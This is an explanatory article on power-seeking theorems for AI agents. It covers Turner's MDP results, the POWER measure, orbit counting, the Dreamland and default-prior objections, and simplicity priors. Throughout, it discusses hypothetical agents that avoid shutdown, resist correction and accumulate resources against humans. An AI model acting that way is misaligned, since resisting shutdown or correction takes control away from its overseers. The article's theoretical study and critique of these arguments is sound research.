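# Do trained AI systems have the kinds of goals that power-seeking theorems assume?

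## What do the power-seeking theorems say?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about which actions serve the largest share of possible goals. Alexander Turner and several co-authors proved most of them between 2019 and 2022. In the environments the theorems cover, an agent that pursues its goal perfectly will do at least as well by staying in operation and keeping its options open as by accepting shutdown, for most of the goals it might have. Some researchers see this as a reason to expect that highly capable AI systems would resist human control. Others reply that the theorems count goals no real system would have. Which side is right depends on what kinds of goals, if any, AI systems acquire in training.

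The idea behind the theorems is older than the mathematics. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources, "unless explicitly counteracted". His conference talk on the same argument, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so shutdown is a very poor outcome for its goal, and it will act to prevent shutdown even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Space, time, energy and matter are also useful for almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that some means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range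 of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the claim that certain means would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue those means. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad, who also values fairness and other people's welfare, would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught. The informal argument also leaves open how wide "a wide range of goals" is, and how to count goals in order to check. Turner's theorems give a way to count them within a precise model.

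### States, actions, rewards and policies

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. In the video game Pac-Man, a state is everything on the screen at one moment: the maze, the remaining pellets, the ghosts and the player. An action is a move in one direction. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the player got there. Some states are terminal, meaning no action leads out of them. Examples include a "game over" screen that stays up forever and, in many models of robots and software agents, shutdown.

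These theorems represent the agent's goal as a reward function, which can assign any number to each state. Pac-Man's ordinary scoring favours states in which the player has just eaten something, but a reward function could also give 1 to a single arrangement of ghosts and 0 to every other screen.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.25 now if γ is 0.5, and 0.81 if γ is 0.9. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, such as "turn back whenever a ghost is ahead". An optimal policy earns the most discounted reward possible.

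Which policy is optimal can depend on γ. Suppose an agent is one step from a state with reward 0.6 and two steps from a state with reward 0.9. It can stay in either state forever, and it gets no reward on the way. At γ = 0.5, the total discounted reward is 0.6 for the nearer state and 0.45 for the farther one, so the optimal policy goes to the nearer state. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 5.4 and 7.29, so the optimal policy goes to the farther one. As γ approaches 1, the number of steps to a state stops mattering, and only where the agent ends up matters. In that limit, Turner and co-authors compare policies by their average reward per step.

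### Measuring power

The central paper is Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published in 2021. It starts from a familiar philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value of a state, written V\*(s, γ), is the most discounted reward that an agent starting in state s can collect for a given reward function R. Averaging over many reward functions gives a measure of how useful it is to be in that state when the goal could be any of them. With two corrections, this is the quantity that Turner and colleagues call POWER:

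POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the current state's reward, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward. Otherwise the sum would tend to grow without limit as γ approached 1.

A small map from the paper illustrates the formula. From the starting point, an agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state, and it can never come back. Each room has two states beyond its entrance. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. In the left room, it can stay only in the lower state. If it moves to the upper one, it must return at the next step. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, here with every number between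 0 and 1 equally likely. Statisticians call such draws independent and identically distributed, or IID.

| State | What the agent can do there | POWER | At γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Remain | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Lower state, left room | Remain, or alternate with the upper state | (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| Lower state, right room | Remain, or move to the other state and remain there | 2/3 | 0.67 |

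The value for shutdown is the easiest to derive. The agent receives the same reward at every future step, and that reward is a single uniform draw, so its mean is 1/2.

In the right room the agent can get the better of two rewards at every future step. The larger of two uniform draws is below x only if both draws are, which happens with probability x². Its density is therefore 2x, and its mean is the integral of x · 2x from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. The same reasoning gives a mean of n/(n + 1) for the best of n draws, so each further option raises the mean, but by less than the one before.

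For the left room, call the lower state's reward x and the upper state's reward y. If x is larger, the agent stays in the lower state. If y is larger, it does best by alternating, since it must return to the lower state after each visit to the upper one. It then collects y on odd steps and x on even steps. In both cases it gets the larger reward on odd steps, which averages 2/3, and x on even steps, which averages 1/2. Discounting weights odd and even steps in the ratio 1 to γ, so the weighted mean is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). When γ is close to 0, this is almost 2/3, because nearly all the weight is on the first step, where the agent can choose the larger reward. As γ rises, the even steps count for more, and the mean falls towards 7/12.

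All of these numbers are for the uniform IID distribution. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution concentrated on the single goal "be in the shutdown state" would give shutdown the highest POWER on the map.

### Why shutdown is rarely the best place to end up

POWER measures how good a position is on average over goals. It does not directly give the share of goals for which an agent would go there, and a move to a state with higher POWER can be optimal for fewer goals. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet under uniform IID rewards the first move is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner explained this with the example of someone whose teleporter can reach every place on Earth except one. Spending a little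 time upgrading the teleporter to reach the last place would increase the person's power, but for almost every destination it would be a waste of time.

The share of goals that favour shutdown can be calculated directly for an agent that maximises average reward and can settle either in shutdown or in any one of k other states. Only the final state matters, so shutdown is optimal exactly when its reward is the highest of the k + 1. If rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID), each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that shutdown is optimal is 1/(k + 1). That is a half with one alternative, a tenth with nine, and one in a thousand with 999. The result holds for any continuous distribution, not only the uniform one.

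The two-room map departs slightly from the formula because one way to settle, alternating in the left room, shares a state with another. For an agent that maximises average reward, integration gives a probability of about 0.24 that shutdown is best. By symmetry, each of the two states in the right room has the same probability, so going right is best with probability 0.47 and going left with probability 0.29. The advantage over shutdown comes from states beyond the next step. An agent with γ at 0 considers only the next state, so left, right and shutdown are each best a third of the time.

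### The general results

Turner and colleagues prove versions of this for whole classes of environments without assuming IID rewards. Their results hold for "most" reward functions, where "most" is defined by counting rearrangements of the rewards among the states.

One result is that, under two conditions, the action that leaves an agent more options tends to be optimal, whatever the discount rate. First, everything the agent could do after the other action must have an exact counterpart among the things it could do after this one, with different states in the same roles. Second, the agent must be able to reach the states in question only through these two actions. On the map, the right room contains a copy of the left room and something more, so going right tends to beat going left. In Turner's everyday example on AXRP, a person planning a shopping trip can ring a friend to ask for a lift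 or to say "I hate you". After the polite call, the person could still do whatever was possible after the insult, and could also get the lift. The result applies to few realistic environments because the copy has to be exact.

A second result makes weaker assumptions about the environment, but it applies only to agents that maximise average reward. It concerns any single state in which the agent could remain forever. If there is at least one other such state, then for most reward functions it is optimal to end up elsewhere at least as often as it is optimal to end up there, and strictly more often if there are two or more others. The agent may still pass through the state, as a robot might cross the middle of a room on its way somewhere else. The result implies only that it tends not to stay there for good. But an agent cannot leave shutdown, so it must never enter if it is to end up anywhere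 else. For most reward functions, the optimal policy therefore avoids shutdown completely.

In the paper's Pac-Man example, the player is at a junction with a ghost just to the left. Going left leads to immediate death and one particular game-over screen, while going any other way leaves thousands of final situations within reach. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of the game but replace its score with a reward function that can vary. Some reward functions make it best to die at once. But if the reward for the early game-over screen is swapped with the reward for, say, the screen that follows a death on level 53, any of these becomes a reward function for which the player should survive at least until level 53. Such swaps are always possible, and there are many late screens to swap with, so surviving the ghost is optimal for most reward functions, including many that have nothing to do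 with eating pellets.

The argument depends on how the model divides the world into states. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked what would happen if the game ended on the same blank screen regardless of how the player did. Turner agreed that the result would then fail for agents that maximise average reward, because every game would end in the same state and they would not necessarily tend to stay alive. He suggested looking instead at agents with γ slightly below 1, for which what happens before the game ends still counts.

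Thorstad pushes the same point further. Replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can move about freely but which it can never leave, each one standing for something like counting sheep. Now the count runs the other way. If Dreamland has m states and there are k places to settle outside it, an agent with IID rewards that maximises average reward does best to enter Dreamland with probability m/(m + k), which comes as close to 1 as anyone likes if m is large enough. Thorstad sees a dilemma here. Either a sophisticated agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do, or it really would go in and stay, in which case developers have a cheap way of taking agents out of action. I̶n̶ ̶

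either case the result depends on a modelling choice, namely how many states "off" amounts to, and nothing in the mathematics settles it.

### A probability, a majority and a forecast

People who cite these theorems can mean quite different things by them, and evidence for one reading may not support another.

The probability 1/(k + 1) is correct if rewards are IID. A different distribution over goals can give a different number, so anyone who applies the figure to AI has to defend the assumption that AI systems' goals are distributed this way.

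The general theorems are about a majority of the permutations of a reward function, and they hold whatever reward function one starts from. Turning that majority into a probability requires an assumption about how likely each permutation is, which depends on where goals come from. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their count gives every permutation equal weight, and that in practice people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others.

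In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) goes further and makes a forecast about trained systems. He writes that since most agent goals conflict with human ones, the theorems suggest that "the agent would very probably resist correction". Deriving this from the theorems requires assuming that the system acts roughly like an optimal policy for some goal, that its surroundings have the structure the theorems require, and that its goal is about as likely to be power-seeking as the count of permutations indicates.

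The 2021 paper is more careful. It conjectures that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. But it warns that learned policies are rarely optimal, that in many real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world, and that the results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Turner told AXRP that the paper by itself should not much change anyone's estimate of real-world risk. In 2023, Turner added a note to an early write-up, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the write-up "practically irrelevant to alignment" (alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend).

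The word "reward" makes it look easier than it is to forecast the behavior of trained systems from the theorems. Training reward is the signal developers use to update a system during training. A learned goal is whatever outcomes the trained system actually steers towards, if any, and it may differ from the training reward.

The theorems assume that the agent pursues the reward function as its goal, so they help forecast a trained system's behavior only if they also apply to the goals it learned. Turner describes one way those goals might differ from the reward function. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, and the agents come to pursue objectives that merely correlated with task reward during training, such as staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions with other AIs. In this scenario, survival is part of the learned goal, so no theorem about instrumental convergence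 is needed to explain why the agent resists shutdown. Learned goals could also differ from the reward function harmlessly, if training produced a system with no far-reaching goals.

Turner and colleagues write that we should expect power-seeking from an arbitrary reward function. They acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify a good one, but say it may be hard to find reward functions without bad power-seeking incentives. Thorstad replies that this difficulty is what needs an argument, and that counting permutations does not supply one. For example, an agent that meets an old lady can help, insult, mug or murder her. Most permutations of the correct moral values would rank something else above helping, but that is no reason to expect an agent with even moderate moral motivation to mug her. Similarly, developers choose an AI system's data, rewards and tests with particular behaviour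 in mind, so its goal is not picked at random, even when they choose badly.

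## Does the argument survive without uniformly random rewards?

The general theorem does not require uniformly random rewards. Turner and colleagues prove it for any probability distribution over reward functions, including one that puts all its weight on a single reward function the designer already knows. The objection that real goals are not IID draws applies only to the 1/(k + 1) calculation, which is a special case.

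The theorem applies "for any distribution", but it concerns all the rearranged versions of that distribution taken together, and the original is only one of them. So if a designer is certain that an agent's only goal is to be in the shutdown state, the agent will shut down, even though the theorem covers this case.

### Orbits and "most"

A permutation reassigns a set of rewards among the states. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can turn it into. With three states and rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the orbit has three members, one for each state that could have the 1. With ten states and ten different rewards, it has 10! members, or about 3.6 million.

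Turner and colleagues define "most" by comparing two courses of action, such as avoiding shutdown and accepting it. Avoidance is better for most reward functions if, in every orbit, the members for which it is strictly better are at least as numerous as those for which acceptance is strictly better. The remaining members are ties, so avoidance is at least as good as acceptance for at least half of every orbit. This is stronger than a claim about half of all reward functions, because it rules out any orbit in which acceptance is strictly better for most members.

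For an agent that maximises average reward, the proof pairs each reward function in the orbit that favours shutdown with its own partner that favours avoiding it. It starts with a function for which shutdown is strictly the best place to end up, and swaps shutdown's reward with that of another state in which the agent could remain forever. The other state now has a higher reward than shutdown, so the agent should avoid shutdown. Making the same swap again restores the original function, so two different functions can never turn into the same one. The functions that favour shutdown therefore cannot outnumber those that favour avoiding it.

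Some members that favour avoiding shutdown have no shutdown-favouring partner. If a third state has the highest reward, the swap leaves it highest, so the agent avoids shutdown both before and after. Because of these unpaired members, those that favour avoidance usually outnumber those that favour shutdown by a wide margin. With k other states to swap with, each shutdown-favouring member has k different partners, because each swap puts the top reward in a different state. The ratio is then at least k to 1.

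The same idea works for larger sets of options. If everything the agent could do after going left has a counterpart among the things it could do after going right, a single permutation swaps each left-hand state with its counterpart. Applying that permutation to any reward function that makes left strictly better produces one that makes right strictly better.

Turner explains the advance over his earlier IID results with the game Minesweeper, in which a player clicks on tiles and loses by hitting a hidden mine. The earlier results were like learning that at least half the tiles have mines. A player who has reason to click only on the left need not worry much about that, because the mines might all be on the right. The orbit result is like learning that at least one tile has a mine in every pair of mirror images across the board's diagonal. Either the player's method of choosing tiles or its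 mirror image then hits a mine at least half the time. A player who can tell which tile of a pair is safe can still win every game.

### A designer who usually succeeds

In the earlier example of the average-reward agent with nine alternatives to shutdown, if all ten rewards are different, shutdown is optimal for a tenth of the reward functions in the orbit and avoiding it is optimal for the rest.

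Now suppose a designer wants the agent to accept shutdown and has a method that produces a shutdown-favouring goal 95% of the time. If arrangements within each group are equally likely, the method spreads 95% of the probability over the tenth of the orbit that favours shutdown and 5% over the rest. Each shutdown-favouring arrangement is then 171 times as likely as each of the others. The agent will probably accept shutdown, even though nine-tenths of the arrangements still favour avoiding it.

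This is consistent with the theorems, including the version that applies to distributions. Permuting the designer's distribution gives ten distributions, one for each state that could be the 95% favourite. In nine of them, shutdown is best with a probability of only about 0.6%, so they favour avoiding shutdown, as the theorem requires. The tenth is the designer's own, in which shutdown is the 95% favourite.

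IID rewards are different because rearranging rewards among states leaves an IID distribution unchanged. Its orbit has only one member, so a result that holds for a majority of the orbit must hold for the distribution itself, and the theorem then gives a comparison of probabilities. The same is true of any other distribution that is unchanged by rearranging the states. For all other distributions, comparing probabilities requires an assumption about how likely each member of the orbit is.

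Turner and colleagues concede that some reward functions may be more likely than others. The dispute is over how much counting reward functions can show if they aren't equally likely.

### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that it is worth very little. His example uses the two-room map, which has eight states. An agent values shutdown at 3, the starting point and the entrance to each room at 0, the other two states in the left room at 2 each, and the other two in the right room at 1 each. This agent shuts itself down. It would enter the right room if the 3 were swapped with one of the 1s, and the left room if the 3 were swapped with one of the 2s.

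Because some values repeat, this orbit has only 1,680 members. For an agent that maximises average reward, shutdown is strictly best in 321 of them and tied for best in 149. One of the rooms is strictly better in the other 1,210, so the theorem holds by a wide margin. But the agent acts only on the values it has, not on the other 1,679 lists. Thorstad calls facts about permuted values "motivationally inert". An agent that is unsure what its rewards are already includes that uncertainty in its calculation, as Thorstad pointed out in his 2024 paper, so it has no reason to consider the permutations as well.

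Perhaps, then, the count is about other agents that developers might have built. On this reading, an agent that accepts shutdown is lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the permuted lists of values, most of which favour avoiding shutdown. Developers who train many such agents should therefore expect many of them to resist. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural way to take the argument, but replies with a new version of the old-lady example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With different parents, genes and upbringing, he might have had these values the other way round, but it isn't plausible that this could easily have happened. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of permutations that put a crime first from a half to three-quarters, but doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to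 commit one.

This seems right as a point about what follows from the theorem. How easily an agent could have ended up with other values depends on how it acquires values, and the model doesn't include that process.

The example is weaker evidence that an AI system's values would be as secure as Thorstad's. People know a good deal about how children become adults who don't rob old ladies, and they have billions of cases to learn from. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning and training data to conclude that eliminating itself is better than disempowering humanity. He may be right, but a system could reach that conclusion and not act on it, and his 2024 paper treats moral understanding and moral motivation as separate. Counting permutations does not help determine whether training will produce the motivation.

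### Power-seeking as a default

One reply is that the count describes what to expect before we know anything about an agent's goals. Turner and colleagues qualify their claim about arbitrary reward functions with the words "in the absence of prior information".

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the fullest defence of this idea. Tarsney also imagines drawing an agent's final goals at random, but says explicitly that the randomness represents an observer's ignorance. An observer who knows nothing about the goals has no reason to think that the agent is more likely to value one outcome than another. The observer should therefore treat any assignment of values to outcomes as exactly as probable as each of its permutations, and rule out no assignment in advance. On this view, equal counting describes the observer's ignorance and doesn't assume that training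 selects goals at random.

Thorstad's first objection is about whether the agent could easily have had other values. With the reply, the argument depends instead on whether anyone knows which values the agent has, and an observer may not know this even if training could have produced only one result.

In the ten-state example, someone who starts from ignorance gives odds of nine to one against a shutdown-favouring goal. To become 95% confident that the agent has such a goal, they need evidence that is 171 times as likely if the goal favours shutdown as if it doesn't. With 999 alternatives instead of nine, the figure is about 19,000. The designer's intentions, the training data and test results all count as evidence, and together they may be strong enough to meet the standard that the default sets.

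Tarsney treats whether they can meet it as a separate question. The argument from a default tendency to catastrophe also needs the premise that it is hard to be very confident, before deployment, that training has removed the tendency. Tarsney supports this premise by arguing that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goals, and that it may be difficult to give a system the intended values, or at least to be sure of having done so before it acts in the world. But he says it is currently unclear whether reliably removing bad default tendencies will be hard, and he isn't sure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

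The default reply answers the objection that permutations are irrelevant, but it supports a more modest conclusion. It applies fully only when nobody knows anything about a system's goals, and developers always know at least a little. Even under complete ignorance, other models lead to different results. Thorstad cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in which only a few means, including preserving one's options, are convergent.

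### How much small mistakes matter

Another reply is that even well-intentioned designers may find it hard to specify a safe reward function, as Turner and colleagues argue. Turner went further on the AXRP podcast (2021), suggesting that safe objectives might be a very narrow target because, for every utility function, the vast majority of permuted variants favour power-seeking.

The proof does show that, for any goal that favours shutdown, a single mistake that swaps the rewards of two states can make it best to avoid shutdown. How likely designers are to make that mistake is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on what kinds of errors they make. Suppose a designer intends shutdown to have the highest reward. The table gives the probability that some other state ends up with a higher reward, for three invented kinds of error.

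| Kind of error | 9 alternatives | 999 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| With probability 5%, all the rewards are shuffled at random | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Two states, chosen at random, exchange rewards | 20% | 0.2% |
| Each alternative has its own independent 0.1% chance of a reward above shutdown's | 0.9% | 63% |

In the first row, the number of alternatives hardly matters because the risk can never exceed 5%, however many bad arrangements the orbit contains. This is close to Thorstad's point about adding blackmail and murder to the list. In the second row, extra alternatives make the agent safer because a random exchange is less likely to involve shutdown.

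The third row is the case that should worry a designer, because a capable optimiser looks for the highest reward it can reach. A single overvalued state among a thousand is enough to draw it away from shutdown. If errors are like this, having many alternatives is dangerous even if the designer values each one correctly 99.9% of the time.

The theorem gives no reason to favor one row over the others. The third row also assumes that mistakes about different states are independent, which is doubtful. A designer who overvalues one outcome will probably overvalue similar ones, so a thousand states may provide only a few independent chances for error. The reply describes a real way for small errors to have large effects, but how often they do depends on training.

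### Dreamland and the counting of states

Thorstad's Dreamland problem threatens the default reply more directly. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless sleeping states. In the ten-state example, the odds were nine to one against switching off. Replacing the shutdown state with 81 sleeping states makes them nine to one in favour of going to sleep.

This also applies to agents that care about more than where they end up. Looking at agents that discount the future slightly, as Turner suggested for a Pac-Man game with a single final screen, doesn't help with Dreamland. Thorstad relies on the theorem about keeping options open, which holds at every discount rate and requires only that Dreamland contain a copy of what the agent could do elsewhere. On the two-room map, three sleeping states are enough, provided the agent can stay in any of them or move freely between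 them.

On one horn of Thorstad's dilemma, most agents would enter Dreamland, which would give developers an easy remedy. Developers should not rely on it, because it would work only if real goals were spread evenly over the orbit. A system built to make paperclips would gain no more from counting sheep in Dreamland than from being shut down. But anyone who rejects the remedy for that reason must also reject equal counting as a way to predict what real systems will do.

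Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the other view, that a sophisticated agent treats the sleeping states as much the same. A defender of the theorems could then count all of Dreamland as one option, which returns the odds to nine to one against it. But the same treatment has to apply outside Dreamland. If the nine alternatives amount to only two kinds of outcome under the agent's goal, there are three options in all, and Dreamland comes out best a third of the time.

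This is an old problem for arguments from ignorance. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals must decide what counts as one outcome before treating all outcomes alike, and ignorance gives no basis for that decision. Tarsney's requirement that permutations be equally probable applies to a given set of outcomes, so it implies one default for the map with a single shutdown state and the opposite default for the map with Dreamland.

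The defender's best answer is that agents' goals will mostly concern the outside world. People build these systems to do things in the world, so the systems' goals will probably distinguish between many outcomes there but not between sleeping states. This is plausible, and if it is true, the informal case for instrumental convergence survives Dreamland, because an agent with such a goal loses as much by going to sleep as by shutting down. But this answer relies on a claim about the content of learned goals, and counting permutations was supposed to make such claims unnecessary. If the claim is true, some members of an orbit are also far more likely than others, because a goal that responds to only a few features of the world, or has a short description, usually loses that property when its rewards are shuffled among the states.

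## What happens if simpler goals are more likely?

A goal for an AI system has to be written in a finite amount of text or code, and this alone rules out most reward functions in practice. Suppose an environment has 1,000 states and each state can have one of 1,024 rewards, so that recording one reward takes 10 bits. A reward function drawn uniformly at random is almost always a table of numbers with no pattern, which takes about 10,000 bits to write down, while "give 1 to state 7 and 0 to every other state" fits on one line.

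An object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity (K), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) suggests thinking of the programs as written in Python, with no imported packages and unlimited memory. There are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so few objects can have short descriptions. In the 1,000-state environment, the chance that a uniformly drawn goal has a description even 100 bits shorter than the full table is less than one in 10³⁰.

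A simplicity prior is a probability distribution that halves a goal's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. The probability of a goal R is therefore proportional to 2^−K(R), where K(R) is the number of bits in its shortest description. A goal that takes 30 bits to describe is 1,024 times as probable as one that takes 40. *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity* presents this kind of distribution as a rigorous version of Occam's razor, because it gives regular objects high probability and irregular ones low probability.

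Several people who discussed Turner's results online thought a simplicity prior, which makes simpler goals more likely, was a better model of AI systems' goals than a uniform draw. The commenter Ofer proposed weighting each reward function by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues it, which would probably involve a simplicity prior. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that any goal a system represents explicitly must be relatively simple. For goals that a system learns, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) calls a simplicity prior the natural choice, citing evidence that machine learning tends to find simple functions.

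Tarsney's argument that power-seeking is the default assumes that shuffling a goal's rewards among outcomes doesn't change its probability. A simplicity prior violates this assumption, because shuffling a simple goal's rewards usually makes it complex and therefore less likely. The argument also assumes that goals giving every outcome the same reward have probability zero, but a simplicity prior gives them positive probability, since "always 0" is about as short as a program can be. An argument from simplicity therefore needs a different basis.

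### Turner's bound

In 2021, Turner argued that a short addition to a harmless goal is enough to produce a goal that favours power. He concluded that such goals can't be so contorted that every reasonably simple way of choosing a goal will avoid them.

Suppose a program computes a reward function R that makes the option-closing action best. In the environments the power-seeking theorems cover, a single permutation of the states, φ, turns every such function into one that makes the option-preserving action best. A second program can compute the permuted version of R by using φ to find the partner of the state it receives, running the original program on that partner, and returning the result.

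The second program contains the first, a description of φ and a few instructions to connect them. If the connecting instructions take c bits, the new goal is at most K(φ) + c bits longer than the old one, and its weight is at least 2^−(K(φ)+c) times the old goal's weight. The permutation never turns two different goals into the same one, so the weights can be added up without counting anything twice:

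P(power-seeking) ≥ 2^−(K(φ)+c) × P(not power-seeking)

Here "power-seeking" means only that preserving options is strictly best in the situation in question.

The bound's usefulness depends on the exponent. If the swap and the connecting instructions take 20 bits, power-seeking goals have at least about a millionth of the probability of the others. If they take 1,000 bits, the factor is about one in 10³⁰¹, which is too small to be useful. The factor is always above zero, but that doesn't help, because a simplicity prior gives some probability to every goal that a program can compute.

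Turner said the result shows that simplicity priors give power-seeking a "non-negligible" probability. He granted that the lower bound looked weak, but thought it was probably too low by several orders of magnitude. The bound counts only the power-seeking goals that one permutation produces, and it is calculated as if the program for each one had to specify a harmless goal and then permute it, even if a much shorter program exists. He did not claim to have shown that power-seeking goals are more likely than other goals, and he noted that some programming languages might give the other goals especially short programs.

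### The cost of describing the environment

Turner originally said that the number of extra bits was reasonably small and did not depend on the environment. He reasoned that a program can find φ by brute force, trying every permutation of the states until one meets the theorem's conditions. The instructions for this search are short, however large the environment is.

But the search cannot check the conditions without knowing where each action leads, so the program must also contain a description of the environment. Turner accepted this and corrected the claim. He explained that if the input's length were not counted, every string would have a very short description, because a program could simply repeat its input. The corrected bound gets weaker as environments get more complex.

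The loss can be severe. In an environment with 1,000 states and two actions, a plain table of where each action leads has 2,000 entries of 10 bits each, or 20,000 bits. A regular environment can be described in far fewer. The rules of Pac-Man, for example, are much shorter than a list of every screen and its successors. But Ofer estimated that even for a very simple environment, the description and the checking procedure would together take well over 100 bits, which puts the factor below one in 10³⁰. Ofer added that the goals might be more probable than this, but that the proof didn't show it.

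The search isn't always necessary. If the question is only whether an agent that maximises average reward will accept shutdown, the program can simply swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one other state in which the agent could stay forever. It has to specify both states, which takes at most 10 bits each if there are 1,000 states. In a model that records the position of every atom, specifying a typical state would take an enormous number of bits, although a few states might have short descriptions.

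We can also drop the second state. For any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, a short program can change the reward for shutdown from r to r/4 and every other reward from r to (1 + r)/2. Shutdown then has a reward of at most 1/4 and every other state has at least 1/2, so the agent avoids shutdown if it can, whatever the original goal was. The program must recognise shutdown, but it needs no other information about the environment. If these instructions take 20 bits, a simplicity prior over such goals assigns a probability of at least about one in a million to goals that favour avoiding shutdown, however complicated the world is.

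This makes the bound hold for shutdown, but it also makes the bound's usefulness unclear. If the two formulas are swapped, the program gives shutdown the highest reward instead, so goals that favour accepting shutdown also have a probability of at least one in a million. Together, the two bounds are consistent with odds of almost a million to one in either direction.

### Can many permutations make up the loss?

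The proof uses one permutation, but with 999 alternatives to shutdown, each goal that favours shutdown has 999 partners that favour avoiding it. Together, the partners might be more probable than the original goal even if each is a little less probable.

Shah suggested something like this in the comments on a related result by Turner, after another reader asked whether a more realistic prior would undo the theorems. He said that for every goal that doesn't favour the behaviour in question, there would be N goals that do, each at most a small constant number of bits longer. So the numbers would change, but the conclusion would probably be similar.

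Ofer replied that the extra length could not be constant. A program that produces one variant has to specify which of the N it is, which takes about log₂(N) bits. Each variant therefore has at most about 1/N of the original's weight, so all N together have at most about the same weight as the original. With 999 variants, specifying one takes about 10 bits and divides its weight by about 1,000, which cancels the advantage of their number.

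Shah agreed and added a log N term to the extra length. Under the amended argument, power-seeking would be at worst a little less probable than its opposite, and he thought the true probability could well be higher. Ofer then pointed out that the remaining "small constant" had to include a representation of the whole environment, and Shah retracted the original claim. He still thought similar results would probably hold in practice, but he now considered the case for them weaker and the effect probably smaller.

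Ofer's first point still holds if some of the variants have shorter names. In the usual definition of a simplicity prior, no valid program is the beginning of another, so a machine reading the bits knows where each program ends. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of names that follow this rule, 2^−length, add up to at most 1, so a short name for one variant requires longer names for others. If every variant also carries c bits of other instructions, their combined weight is at most 2^−c times the original's. With c at 20, the guaranteed odds for 999 variants are about one to a million, compared with 999 to 1 when every arrangement counts equally.

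When Turner corrected his bound, he left open another way to recover the loss. He wrote that at least half of the permutations of any harmless goal favour power, and that surely they can't all be complex. Some are indeed simple. For ten states in a numbered list, "reverse the list" is a very short instruction, and it always moves shutdown's reward to a different state. But simple permutations are rare. Of the 3.6 million permutations of ten states, fewer than 1,024 can have descriptions shorter than 10 bits. A few simple permutations could bring the guaranteed minimum probability of power-seeking goals close to the probability of harmless ones. Showing that power-seeking goals are *more* probable would require something other than permutations of harmless goals.

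### Which goals are short to begin with?

Some of the simplest goals favour staying in operation without being permuted. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is one, provided the agent has to be running for paperclips to get made. The same goes for maximising money in an account, points in a game or hours of video watched. Goals of the form "maximise this quantity" are among the shortest anyone could write, and people who build AI systems often write them.

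Other short goals favour shutdown or no particular outcome. The table lists four programs in simplified Python, where `s` is the current state, `s.off` is 1 if the agent is off and 0 otherwise, and `s.clips` is the number of paperclips. The world starts without paperclips, and only the agent can make them.

| Program for the reward | Characters | What is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| `0` | 1 | Anything |
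| `s.off` | 5 | Shutting down |
| `s.clips` | 7 | Staying on and making paperclips |
| `-s.clips` | 8 | Never making one, which shutdown guarantees |

If each character takes eight bits, the goal of being off is 16 bits shorter than the goal of making paperclips, which makes it 65,536 times as probable. Renaming the two variables `s.shutdown` and `s.c` would make the paperclip goal 56 bits shorter than the shutdown goal, and about 7 × 10¹⁶ times as probable, without changing anything about the agent or the world.

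The problem remains under real definitions of complexity, which use the length of the shortest program of any kind on a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. The post *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior* explains how to build a universal machine that favours any chosen goal. For example, the one-bit program "1" can output the chosen goal, while every other program must begin with twenty 0s. The new machine can still do everything the old one could, using programs 20 bits longer. But the chosen goal now has more than 500,000 times the weight of all the others combined, and adding more 0s brings its probability as close to 1 as one likes. The simplicity prior can therefore make catastrophe almost certain or almost impossible, depending on whether the chosen goal is catastrophic or harmless.

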